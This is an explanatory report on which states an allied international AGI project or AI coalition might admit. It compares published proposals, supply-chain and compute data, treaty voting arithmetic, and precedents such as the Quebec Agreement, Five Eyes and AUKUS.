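# Which states an allied AI coalition should admit

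## What membership in an allied AI coalition would mean

An AI coalition is a group of states that share or jointly guard the chips, electricity, money and skilled people that advanced artificial intelligence requires. An allied project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work people do, would go much further. Several governments, including the United States, would jointly fund and oversee the training of the most advanced AI. Coalitions already exist, but as of December 2026 no joint AGI project does. Several authors have drafted plans for one, and every such plan has to settle which states to admit.

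The terms "AGI" and "coalition" are used in different ways. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a plan with a draft treaty from the research organisation Forethought, sets a stricter bar for AGI by also requiring the systems to do the work more cheaply than human experts. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a coalition as a "loose network of partners" with no formal structure and no need to agree on every part of AI policy. A state can join a network like that easily, and its partners lose little if they come to regret admitting it, but a state with a vote over the most powerful AI in the world is much harder to remove.

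### How things stand in late 2026

Private companies build the most capable models, and most of the leading companies are American. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Industry produced over 90 per cent of the world total. The models are hand-picked and can also qualify through historical significance or citations, so the count is only a rough guide to who leads.

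Governments have so far limited themselves to supply chains. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners: the United Kingdom, three Middle Eastern states (Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) and five countries in the Indo-Pacific (Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore and Australia). All ten take part in Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains launched in December 2025. According to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories regard protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure as a shared endeavour, and they resolved to set up working groups. None promised to train models jointly, pool money or submit to a vote. The text uses the term "super intelligence", President Trump's name for AI. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported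 that the Chinese foreign ministry even so responded by objecting to closed, exclusive groupings.

Joint development has so far only been discussed. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, relaying a report by The Information, describes a staff briefing at OpenAI, a leading American developer. Its chief executive outlined three possible futures, including a single international consortium that would supply models to participating nations. He reportedly preferred another of the three, an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

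### What advanced AI requires, and who has it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. To train one, a developer runs a very large number of specialised chips, often for more than 100 days. "Compute" means these chips and the data centres that house them. Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

Nvidia, an American company, designs the hardware behind more than 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. TSMC's share of the whole contract chipmaking market, which includes chips for phones and other goods, reached 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its nearest rivals were Samsung of South Korea at 5.9 per cent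 and SMIC of China at 5.4 per cent, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The most advanced chipmaking machines come from Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain controlled by so few firms or states that they can halt it, and the clearest example is TSMC's fabrication of leading AI chips.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the chip and feeds it data fast enough. Two South Korean firms dominate the HBM market. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix took 50 per cent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 per cent and the American firm Micron 18 per cent (figures are rounded), according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). China does better in DRAM, the broader class of memory from which manufacturers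 build HBM. The Chinese firm CXMT held 9 per cent of the DRAM market in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

Most of the finished chips end up in the United States. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the country had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025, and China had 15 per cent. Ownership is even more concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together holding 71 per cent of all AI compute, wherever it was located, at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's calculation.

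Electricity is distributed differently among states. AI data centres had 29.6 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, roughly what New York state uses at its peak. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but developers most want power soon. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt data centre and found that a year's delay would cost an American operator about $550 million, more than a doubling of its electricity price would. They estimate from a limited set of projects that a data centre usually takes 22 months to go from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates (before any delay from the war with Iran), 24 in the United States, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. They are more confident in the ranking than in the numbers.

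The United States is less short of money than of any other input to AI. Its biggest technology companies were on course to spend some $670 billion on compute in 2026, about 2 per cent of American GDP, out of a worldwide total of almost $1 trillion. About 80 per cent of the capital cost of a data centre goes on chips and other computing equipment, so a rich new member would mostly be competing with those companies for the same hardware.

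Researchers are the most mobile input to AI development. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, according to Stanford HAI. Switzerland and Singapore have the most per person.

### Taking part without being a member

Most states take part in advanced AI as customers. They send requests to models that run on someone else's computers, and they never hold the weights. This makes them dependent on a supplier that can raise the price or cut off the service, and they cannot stockpile AI in case that happens. Under Forethought's plan, an outside state could earn better terms by staying "in good standing". It would have to refrain from cyberattacks on members and get permission before training any model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations in total. In return, it would get access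 to some models, a small share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty.

A chip supplier sells something the coalition cannot easily replace. The contract is usually between companies, but the supplier's government can impose export controls, which are laws that require a licence before listed goods or know-how go abroad. It can use them to keep chips from China, as the United States would like, or to put pressure on the United States. Forethought counts a threat to withhold chips or chipmaking machines among the few things that might persuade the United States to share control at all. A supplier can therefore comfortably stay outside the coalition as long as it considers payment enough.

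A data-centre host provides land and power. It can tax the operator, inspect the site, insist on local partners and require that certain data stay in the country. It does not automatically control the models that foreign companies train or run there, and those models soon become outdated without regular updates from the provider. Still, a host has more say than a customer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI compute could do real harm by credibly threatening to take it offline.

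An investor puts in money, often through a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), and need not get a vote in return. In Forethought's design, companies and individuals could own part of the project and share in the profits without voting, while states that invested would get votes. Drafters could choose otherwise, and a project that wanted a state's capital but distrusted its government could offer it the same non-voting terms as a company.

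Other states have citizens who do the research. A laboratory can hire these researchers without any agreement with their governments, which get nothing from the hire unless the researchers come home. A government could forbid its citizens to work on a foreign AI project, but the ban would be hard to enforce on people who have already left.

### What full membership adds

Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the global satellite communications network before its privatisation in 2001, is a precedent for joint ownership of a strategic technology. Its members contributed capital and held votes according to how much they used the system, and they received returns on their investment, satellite service and access to technical information, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* sets out. In an AGI project, the equivalents would be votes, some control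 over the model weights and a share of the returns.

A vote in the coalition would carry less power than it might seem. Forethought's plan would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes, enough to carry ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the model or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, the states that help write the rules. The plan has nine founding members, so any four could block a major decision. The United States is the only one that could do so alone.

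Access to the weights could mean a full copy, which a member could run as it pleased but a competent spy could steal. Under the more cautious Forethought plan, the project would, if the technology allows, encrypt the weights and give each founder one part, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The leaders of the founding states would also hold kill switches for the data centres. Both measures are meant to stop the United States from taking sole control once AGI exists. Some risk remains because a data centre needs usable weights to run the model. Unless the hardware itself shields those weights, the security of each site matters as much as the security of the parts.

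Returns are the least exclusive of the three benefits of membership. Members would share profits in proportion to their investment and could buy the best chips. The plan also reserves a tenth of the equity for all countries in good standing, including non-members, but only members would have control.

The baseline for a project of this kind is the United States and its close allies. Forethought starts from the Five Eyes (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) because they already have arrangements for sharing secrets. The argument for including partners is that they can resist if one government turns authoritarian. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) treats this as extremely important because the first AGI project might end up governing the world in practice. But more governments mean more bureaucracy and more places from which secrets can leak.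 Pax Silica, the existing supply-chain coalition, chooses its members on a different basis. After its June 2026 summit it had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, and critics still faulted it for leaving out Canada, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

### Five questions for every candidate

For any state outside the baseline of close allies, the useful comparison is between a project that includes it and one limited to those allies. Five questions help identify what its entry would change.

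1. What would it bring? An input counts for more when few others have it. A state may also bring legitimacy, the standing that makes those affected by a decision accept the decider's right to take it. Forethought concedes that its own small group of founders would be "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

2. Could the coalition have that without membership? A purchase, a lease or a work visa is easier to end than a seat.

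3. How could leakage occur? Leakage is the passage of weights, chips or know-how from a member to a state the coalition means to exclude. It already happens with chips, or appears to: Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth smuggled into China through Malaysia. Such data can point to smuggling without proving any one shipment.

4. What might its government do with the technology? AI makes it cheaper to watch a population, and it could free a ruler from depending on workers and soldiers who might refuse to cooperate.

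5. What would exclusion cost? An excluded state might strike its own bargain with Beijing or help form a rival bloc. If it feared for its independence it might try to steal the weights. A nonaligned state, one that declines to bind itself to either side of a great-power rivalry, may cost little to leave out, or may be the one whose choice tips others.

Corvania, a country invented for this example, is a democracy of six million people with three gigawatts of spare hydropower, a large state fund, a firm that makes a chemical used in chip factories, and a free port that does a lot of business with China.

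Corvania's power is worth having, at about a tenth of the capacity of all the world's AI data centres in 2025. Its fund is worth less, because American companies can raise money elsewhere. But a cloud company can lease the site and chipmakers can buy the chemical without giving Corvania a vote in the coalition. Smugglers could move chips out through the free port once there was a data centre, whether Corvania was a member or only a host, but a founding seat would also put part of the model weights at risk. The present government is harmless enough, but the main opposition party wants face recognition on every street. Elections are held every four years, and a founding seat has no fixed term, so Corvania would still hold it if that party won.

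The risk of refusing Corvania a seat depends almost entirely on who else makes the chemical. If firms in three other countries make it, Corvania can do little but complain. If Corvania is the only supplier, it could sell to China or stop selling to the United States, and the coalition might have to offer it a seat to keep it from doing either.

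## Where published proposals draw the line

Nobody has yet assessed every possible member against all five questions, but several authors have said which states they would admit. The philosopher William MacAskill gives the most detail in his plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", which Forethought published in January 2026. He offers the plan tentatively and is sure that many of the specifics are wrong. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought's overview of this and related papers, describes most of the work as part of a line of research that the organisation does not currently plan to pursue.

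### The nine founders of "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill adds the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany to the Five Eyes. He considers these four essential to the semiconductor supply chain, which gives them hard power over AI development. He leaves out China because he presumes the United States would not accept it as a founder, and Taiwan to make China more likely to join later.

In one proposal, a few democracies would form a coalition, strike a bargain with the United States, and only then invite others. The founding group is kept small on the expectation that it would agree faster. The founders outside the United States would have little say over daily business. The core idea, as Forethought explains it, is that an international project could deliver most of its benefits by giving other countries real influence over relatively few decisions.

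MacAskill prefers several democracies to one because each government would fear domination by the others and would demand checks before joining. He adds that few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want it than a leader picked at random. That argument works best when the median leader decides. Under this plan the United States would decide most things alone, so the argument supports the special rules for major decisions better than the rest of the design.

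Forethought's plan lets any country become a non-founding member by buying equity and accepting the rules, and the draft treaty explicitly invites China, the European Union and "Chinese Taipei". Members need a supermajority to turn away a country that is willing to invest and obey the rules, because the plan treats this as a major decision.

Founders would get rights that other states could not buy. They would hold parts of the encrypted weights, have access to the kill switches, and be the only states allowed to host the project's data centres, even if other states had plenty of cheap power. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The arrangement is meant to be temporary. Members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

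### Who could outvote whom

Under the plan, the United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them, an average of just under 1.9% each. The reserve for countries in good standing would hold another 10%. States, companies and individuals outside the founding group could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

Votes are proportional to equity, but the draft treaty does not specify whether the 10 reserved points carry votes. They probably do not, because the treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for member countries only. The table below shows both possibilities and assumes that non-voting shares are excluded from the total.

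| Shares that vote | Total votes | US share | Extra votes the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6% | None |
| Founders' shares and the reserve | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders' shares and all 23 points for sale, if states buy them | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All shares | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |

In every case the United States keeps its simple majority and its power to block a major decision alone.

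If the reserve does not vote, the United States would also hold at least two-thirds of the votes by itself when the project began, and would do so until other states had bought more than 11 points. Sales to companies would not reduce its share of the votes, because companies get none. If companies bought all 23 points, the United States would permanently keep more than three-quarters of the votes.

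The separate count of founders restrains it on major decisions, because it would need the support of five of the other eight, however few shares they held.

The draft treaty does not include that safeguard. MacAskill's description of the plan requires the founders' agreement, but his treaty text requires only two-thirds of the vote share. The United States could therefore at first choose the developer, release the weights and amend the treaty without any ally's consent. This is probably an oversight, since one of his main aims is to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence, but a prospective founder would be foolish to sign before it is corrected.

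The treaty also doesn't make clear whether the total stays at 100 votes when some shares carry no vote. If it does, the nine founders would start with 67 votes between them, just above the 66.7 needed for a major decision. Any founder with more than a third of a vote could then block such a decision alone until other states bought shares.

A rich latecomer could acquire many votes, because the treaty sets no limit on how much one state may buy. A single state with all 23 points would outvote the eight smaller founders combined. Any country with more than 1 per cent of the investment also gets a seat on the board of governors. But no purchase would add a state to the count of founders, which gives the smaller members their power.

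### What a tenth founder would change

A major decision needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of nine or seven of ten. With a tenth founder, the United States would therefore need six partners instead of five, while four founders could still block a decision. Four opponents would also be easier to find, because the founders other than the United States could form 126 different groups of four, up from 70. With eleven founders, eight would have to agree and four could still block. With twelve, it would take five to block.

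If the newcomer's equity came out of the 15 points, the other founders' average holding would fall from about 1.9 points to 1.7, and the American share would stay the same. The United States is unlikely to offer its own points, because giving up two would cost it its outright majority if all shares voted.

An unreliable tenth founder could do little harm by voting, since it could pass nothing alone and would need three allies to block anything. The greater danger is that it would hold part of the weights and have access to the kill switches. Decrypting the weights would take the agreement of seven founders instead of six, which would make misuse harder, but one more government could shut down the data centres.

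### Admission by conduct

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, proposes a looser coalition of democracies in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and work together to deny them to adversaries. They would also help defend one another and coordinate their safety rules, but each would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei does not propose joint training, so there would be no model weights to divide or voting shares to allocate.

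Amodei would begin with "ideologically aligned democracies" and later admit less aligned countries that were prepared to meet the coalition's standards. He would keep increasing the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of staying outside, ideally until the whole world had joined.

Amodei's requirement that members reject AI-powered repression matters most for the disputed candidates. Members would need safeguards like those he recommends for the United States, including a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home and an end to the government's bulk analysis of personal data bought from private companies. American law still permits such analysis, as Amodei points out, so the United States would have to change its own law to meet the standard. He does not say who would judge whether a member complied. A government that wanted chips could promise all of this, and outsiders would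 struggle to check what its security services did in secret.

He names no members either. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the month before, credits companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States with the technology behind the most advanced chips, and counts all five as democracies. It would be odd for a coalition of democracies built around the chip supply chain to leave any of them out, though the paper does not list them as members. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and stands to gain commercially from the chip restrictions it recommends.

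In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. Under the proposal, outside evaluators would work permanently inside AI companies, and developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

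This appears to leave the line he drew in June unchanged. It would bring China into negotiations but not into the coalition, and The Indian Express reports that he still supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. He also thinks democracies need to preserve their lead, as Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down*. The coalition's purpose would change, since its members would now coordinate on slowing down as well as staying ahead.

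Despite the offer of talks, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to shut China out of global AI governance (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

### Allies without votes

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, in partnership with the leading companies. The members would be liberal democracies allied to the United States: the United Kingdom, European allies such as the Netherlands and France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The Netherlands and the East Asian members would contribute their chip industries, the United Kingdom and Canada their researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia their cheap power.

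In return they would get access to the models, but probably no vote. Belfield thinks formal voting could cause gridlock or leave the United States outvoted, so he expects Washington to consult its allies and then decide. He bases this arrangement on the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries belong to one of three tiers. A country's tier reflects how much it pays, and affects how much technology it receives and how soon it gets the aircraft. The AI project's data centres would be in the United States, under American security.

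An ally that disliked a decision could complain or leave. If enough allies were unhappy, they could build a rival project with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and Canadian, French and Scandinavian electricity. Belfield does not think this threat is very strong, because the East Asian allies rely on the United States to defend them against China. The threat might still be enough to get the allies consulted properly.

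Belfield would exclude China because he thinks the risk of espionage and theft would be too high, so he has no reason to leave out Taiwan for China's sake. The two plans' different treatment of China is the main reason that Taiwan is a full participant in Belfield's plan but only a possible shareholder in Forethought's.

Belfield also compares an allied project with a private one and a purely American one. He ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he calls the question unsettled.

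Cost was a large part of the argument for allies in 2024. Belfield cited *Situational Awareness*, published that year, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described a trillion-dollar computing cluster that would use a fifth of American electricity production. Belfield thought a project that large would probably be beyond any company and would need a state effort. This is less obvious in late 2026, given how much the biggest American technology companies now spend on compute. Their spending is spread across many sites, so nobody has yet paid for a single cluster that large. Even so, allied governments now matter less as a source of money, and the case for including them rests more on their chips and their ability to restrain Washington.

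### Separate circles for secrets and chips

In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a Hoover Institution essay, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) propose three circles of cooperation, with different members in each. They take no position on how soon AGI will arrive, and they think it is too early to decide whether governments should lead the push towards it.

The smallest circle would study what hostile states could do with advanced AI and prepare countermeasures. This could mean building dangerous models to understand them. Zelikow and colleagues would start with the United States and the United Kingdom, whose AI safety institutes were already testing models together, and add other allies on their merits. They warn against automatically extending the circle to the rest of the Five Eyes, because that alliance grew out of the needs of signals intelligence in the Second World War.

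A larger circle would consist of suppliers. Outside China, the countries that dominate the hardware supply chain are the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. The widest circle would share scientific knowledge and discuss safety with everyone, including China. Zelikow and colleagues would also welcome China into a broader suppliers' group if China set up its own safety institute.

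Under Zelikow and colleagues' scheme, South Korea could supply memory without seeing the dangerous models, because making chips does not entitle a country to secrets. Forethought's plan would give South Korea part of the weights, largely because of its place in the supply chain. Keeping suppliers in a separate circle is safer if they accept it, but they might refuse in an AGI project, where the inner group would control the most valuable technology in the world and a supplier could withhold its chips until it was admitted. Zelikow and colleagues did not have to solve that problem, because their inner circle has a narrower, defensive purpose.

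### A project without the United States

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls for a partnership of "AI bridge powers". These are countries that have significant research talent, data and computing infrastructure but are too small to stay at the frontier alone. This definition excludes both the United States and China.

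A bridge power that relies on American or Chinese models can lose its access or have to accept worse terms. If it avoids them, its economy and armed forces may fall behind. Abecassis and colleagues argue that such countries can escape this choice only by pooling their resources. They suggest a few core facilities, contributions in money or in kind, and levels of participation from founding member to research partner.

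These proposals leave the choice of members to the founders. Their co-authors include a former principal scientific adviser to the Indian government and an academic from a leading South Korean university, which suggests that membership might extend beyond Europe and Canada.

The partnership would start far behind the United States and China. According to figures used by Abecassis and colleagues, in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing clusters equivalent to 79,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States and 231,000 for China. The European Union plans five large sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, which would help. The memo projects that a leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028, which several rich countries could raise together, but it warns that such projections are unreliable.

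Researchers might be easier to find than chips. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Those 87 include some who now work for American companies and would have to be persuaded to leave.

The larger weakness, which Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge, is that the partnership would still need chips from American companies. Washington could block the sales, but it might hesitate to do so to countries that supply the machines and memory its own chip companies depend on. This again makes the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea the most important members. The blueprint is useful to those three even if nobody carries it out, because a state with a plausible alternative can ask the United States for more. MacAskill lists the threat of an "Airbus for AGI" among the things that might persuade Washington to share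 control.

### The disputed candidates

The four American-led proposals all include Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, or have criteria that would clearly admit them. They differ over the states in the table below. Where an author does not mention a state, the entry applies the author's general criterion, if one fits.

| Candidate | Forethought | Belfield | Zelikow and colleagues | Amodei |
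|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | May buy shares | Member | Supplier | Eligible as a democracy |
| South Korea | Founder | Member, probably without a vote | Supplier | Eligible as a democracy |
| Israel | May buy shares | Not named | Supplier | Not named |
| Gulf monarchies | May buy shares | Outside, as they are not liberal democracies | Not named | Later, if they meet the standards |
| India | May buy shares | Not named | Not named | Not named |
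| China | May buy shares | Outside | Wider circles only | Outside, unless it meets the standards |

All the proposals include South Korea, but its role varies widely. It could hold part of the model weights and a share in a veto, or just be a valued supplier of memory chips.

Whether Israel qualifies depends on which countries count as essential suppliers. Zelikow and colleagues list Israel, but not Germany, among the countries that dominate the hardware supply chain, while Forethought makes Germany a founder for its role in that supply chain and does not mention Israel. The proposals also differ on France, which is one of Belfield's members but would have to buy shares under Forethought's plan like any other non-founder.

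The Gulf monarchies and India receive the least attention in these proposals. None of the proposals names either as a member, and it is unclear whether either would meet their criteria. Money would qualify a Gulf monarchy for Forethought's lower tier but would not be enough to pass Belfield's test. India is a democracy but not a US treaty ally, so Amodei might admit it early while Belfield might not admit it at all.

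Governments have been less hesitant. India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration, while four of the nine founding members Forethought proposes (Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand) did not.

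## How earlier technology-sharing clubs chose members, from Five Eyes to AUKUS

No state has yet applied to join an AGI project, so the best evidence on how governments choose partners comes from older arrangements for sharing secrets and weapons technology. Several of these began with the same few countries. The United States has since kept other states out, cut partners off for years at a time and, in one case, removed a paying partner from a project while that partner's factories were making parts for it.

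### Britain and the atomic bomb

In 1941 Britain began the world's first research project to design an atomic bomb, and its findings helped persuade the United States to start the Manhattan Project. On 19 August 1943 President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement, a secret pact that pooled their countries' work. Each country promised not to use the weapon against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or passing on information about it. The United States also got a veto over British commercial and industrial uses of atomic energy after the war.

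The United States at first honored Britain's right of consent. British officials formally agreed in July 1945 to the use of the bomb against Japan, a month before the attack on Hiroshima. But the arrangement depended on Roosevelt and Churchill. Roosevelt had died that April, Churchill lost office at the end of July, and Congress had never approved the agreement. American officials could not find their copy of a second secret paper, from 1944, in which the two leaders had promised to keep collaborating after the war.

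In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, which banned sharing weapons information with any foreign country. It made no exception for Britain, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. While senators were drafting the Act, news broke that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. This hurt the case for sharing with Britain. Senator Brien McMahon later told Churchill that there would have been no Act if he had seen the Quebec Agreement, the 1943 deal between Britain and the United States to cooperate on the bomb.

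Britain regained American nuclear cooperation largely by showing that it could build the weapons without American help. A British cabinet committee decided in January 1947 to build a bomb independently. A year later Britain gave up its right of consent over American use of the weapon in return for a limited exchange of information. Talks about closer cooperation collapsed in 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, another physicist from the wartime project, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a thermonuclear design in November 1957. Congress then changed the law to allow weapons cooperation with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. Only Britain could meet that condition, and the two governments signed a new agreement in July 1958.

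A partner in an AGI project could easily repeat Britain's mistake by contributing its researchers and chips early, on a president's word, and then having no leverage over the project once the work was done. A treaty like the one Forethought drafted, once ratified, would be safer than a secret pact. But it would give only partial protection, because American courts follow a later Act of Congress when it conflicts with an earlier treaty.

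### How Five Eyes reached five members and stopped

Five Eyes is an alliance for signals intelligence, the interception of other countries' communications. British and American code-breakers met informally before the United States entered the Second World War. Their governments formalized the cooperation in 1943 and renewed it in 1946, in what became the UKUSA Agreement. The 1946 text treated the British dominions as neither parties nor outsiders. Canada reached its own agreement with the United States in 1949, and a 1956 revision of the main agreement settled the status of Australia and New Zealand. All three had worked with British or American code-breakers during the war and could run listening posts in regions that the two larger partners covered poorly.

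Australia nearly lost its place in Five Eyes before it had fully joined. In 1948 the United States stopped sending it classified information, despite its close ties to Britain, because decrypted Soviet messages had revealed a leak in the Australian foreign ministry. Australia created a domestic security service the next year, with vetting among its main tasks, and the United States restored access in stages.

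No country has joined Five Eyes since 1956. In 2021 a US House subcommittee asked the intelligence agencies to report on the benefits and risks of adding Japan, South Korea, India and Germany, but no invitation followed. Each candidate had its own difficulty. Japan passed its first broad state-secrets law only in 2013, and its system for clearing people in private companies to handle economic secrets dates from 2025. After reports in 2013 that American agencies had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, Germany asked for a mutual promise not to spy, and Washington declined. India was still buying Russian weapons.

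The Five Eyes also had less need for a sixth member than the idea of adding one suggests. Documents leaked by the former American intelligence contractor Edward Snowden describe wider groups around the five, one in Europe that included Germany and another in the Pacific that came to include South Korea and India. Japan reportedly declined to join the Pacific group because it feared its participation would become public. These groups let agencies trade intelligence on chosen subjects without giving new countries access to everything the five shared. Zelikow and colleagues recommend roughly the same arrangement for AI with their separate circles.

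### New Zealand's partial suspension

In February 1985 David Lange's government in New Zealand refused a visit by the American destroyer *Buchanan* because it did not want nuclear weapons in its ports and the United States would not say whether any particular ship carried them. The United States ended joint exercises, cut intelligence sharing and in 1986 suspended its defence obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS, their 1951 treaty with Australia. New Zealand wrote the ban into law in 1987 and has kept it since.

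New Zealand nevertheless remained in Five Eyes. Its signals agency kept working with the others and opened a satellite interception station in 1989. Full sharing with the United States resumed in 2009, according to a leaked American diplomatic cable. New Zealand had lost full access for more than twenty years over a disagreement about warships, though nobody had accused it of leaking anything. A junior member of an AI coalition would have to expect that it could also lose access over unrelated disputes.

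The episode also shows that a senior partner can make fine adjustments to what it shares. Agencies send intelligence daily, so they can withhold one kind of report and keep sending another. The United States could therefore punish New Zealand while still receiving the intelligence New Zealand collected.

### AUKUS Pillar II and its licence exemption

AUKUS is a defence partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in September 2021. Its first pillar is a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and its second, Pillar II, is for joint work on other military technology. *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project*, a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, lists undersea warfare, hypersonic weapons and defences against them, quantum technologies, AI and autonomy, and cyber and electronic warfare, along with periodic competitions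 for industry. All three members belong to Five Eyes, so Pillar II is a good test of how much even very close allies will share.

American arms-export law was an early obstacle for AUKUS. A US company normally needs a licence to send an ally a weapon, component or technical drawing. In its defence act for 2024, Congress told the executive to lift most of these requirements for Australia and the United Kingdom once both had export controls comparable to the American ones, as Perkins Coie's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense And Sensitive Technology Trade With Australia* (2026) explains. Both countries also had to exempt American exporters in return. Australia amended its law, Britain issued a general licence, and the State Department certified both in August 2024. The exemption took effect on 1 September, three years after AUKUS began.

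The Commerce Department had already relaxed its separate controls on goods with both civilian and military uses for Australia and the United Kingdom. In the Federal Register's *Export Control Revisions for Australia, United Kingdom, United States (AUKUS) Enhanced Trilateral* (2024), it cited their status as two of the closest US allies and their robust, recently strengthened export controls. It also cited their participation in the measures against Russia over Ukraine and their membership in all four multilateral groups that coordinate export controls. Membership in those groups cannot count for much by itself, since Japan, South Korea and Turkey also belong to all four.

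The arms exemption is narrower than the phrase "licence-free environment", which the three governments use, suggests. The regulation, in eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation among Australia, the United Kingdom*, sets these main conditions:

- The transfer must be to or within the territory of the three countries.
- Everyone involved must be a national government body, a registered American firm or an "Authorized User", meaning an Australian or British organisation that has passed a vetting process run between the governments.
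- The value must stay below set limits, and the deal must not involve making significant military equipment abroad.
- The item must not be on the Excluded Technology List.

A recipient still needs American permission to send the item on to a fourth country. In December 2025 the State Department added a second exemption for equipment that supports the three countries' forces when they are deployed elsewhere.

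The Excluded Technology List is long. The December 2025 version, in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126*, includes many missile components, technology that protects equipment from tampering, the F-22 fighter and some classified electronics. It also covers the know-how for designing and building crewed submarines, although submarines are the largest part of AUKUS. One commenter complained that this exclusion would disrupt both pillars. The US State Department kept it, replying in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) that continued review was necessary to protect critical technologies.

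By then more than 700 Australian and British organisations had become Authorized Users. Over three months of monitoring, the State Department found that the list disqualified about 18 per cent of licence requests for the two countries. It processed those requests in an average of 16.6 days, so the list often delayed exports rather than preventing them. However, the percentage does not show how much the disqualified technology mattered, and the most sensitive items are the most likely to be on the list.

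The same document shows how hard it can be to add a member later. When a commenter asked for Canada to be included, the State Department answered that Congress had created the exemption only for Australia and the United Kingdom. Canada has an older exemption of its own, so being left out hurts it less than it might seem. Any other candidate would probably need a new law.

### The partners that Pillar II has not added

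In April 2024 the three AUKUS governments said they were ready to consult other countries about joining individual Pillar II projects, and singled out Japan (UK government, *AUKUS partnership to consult with other nations including Japan*, 2024). The submarine work would stay trilateral. In a statement to Parliament, the British defence secretary listed some of the factors they would consider: technological innovation, financing, industrial strengths, the ability to protect sensitive information, and the effect on peace and stability (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 15th April 2024*, 2024). The list did not include democracy, which Amodei and Belfield treat as essential for an AI coalition.

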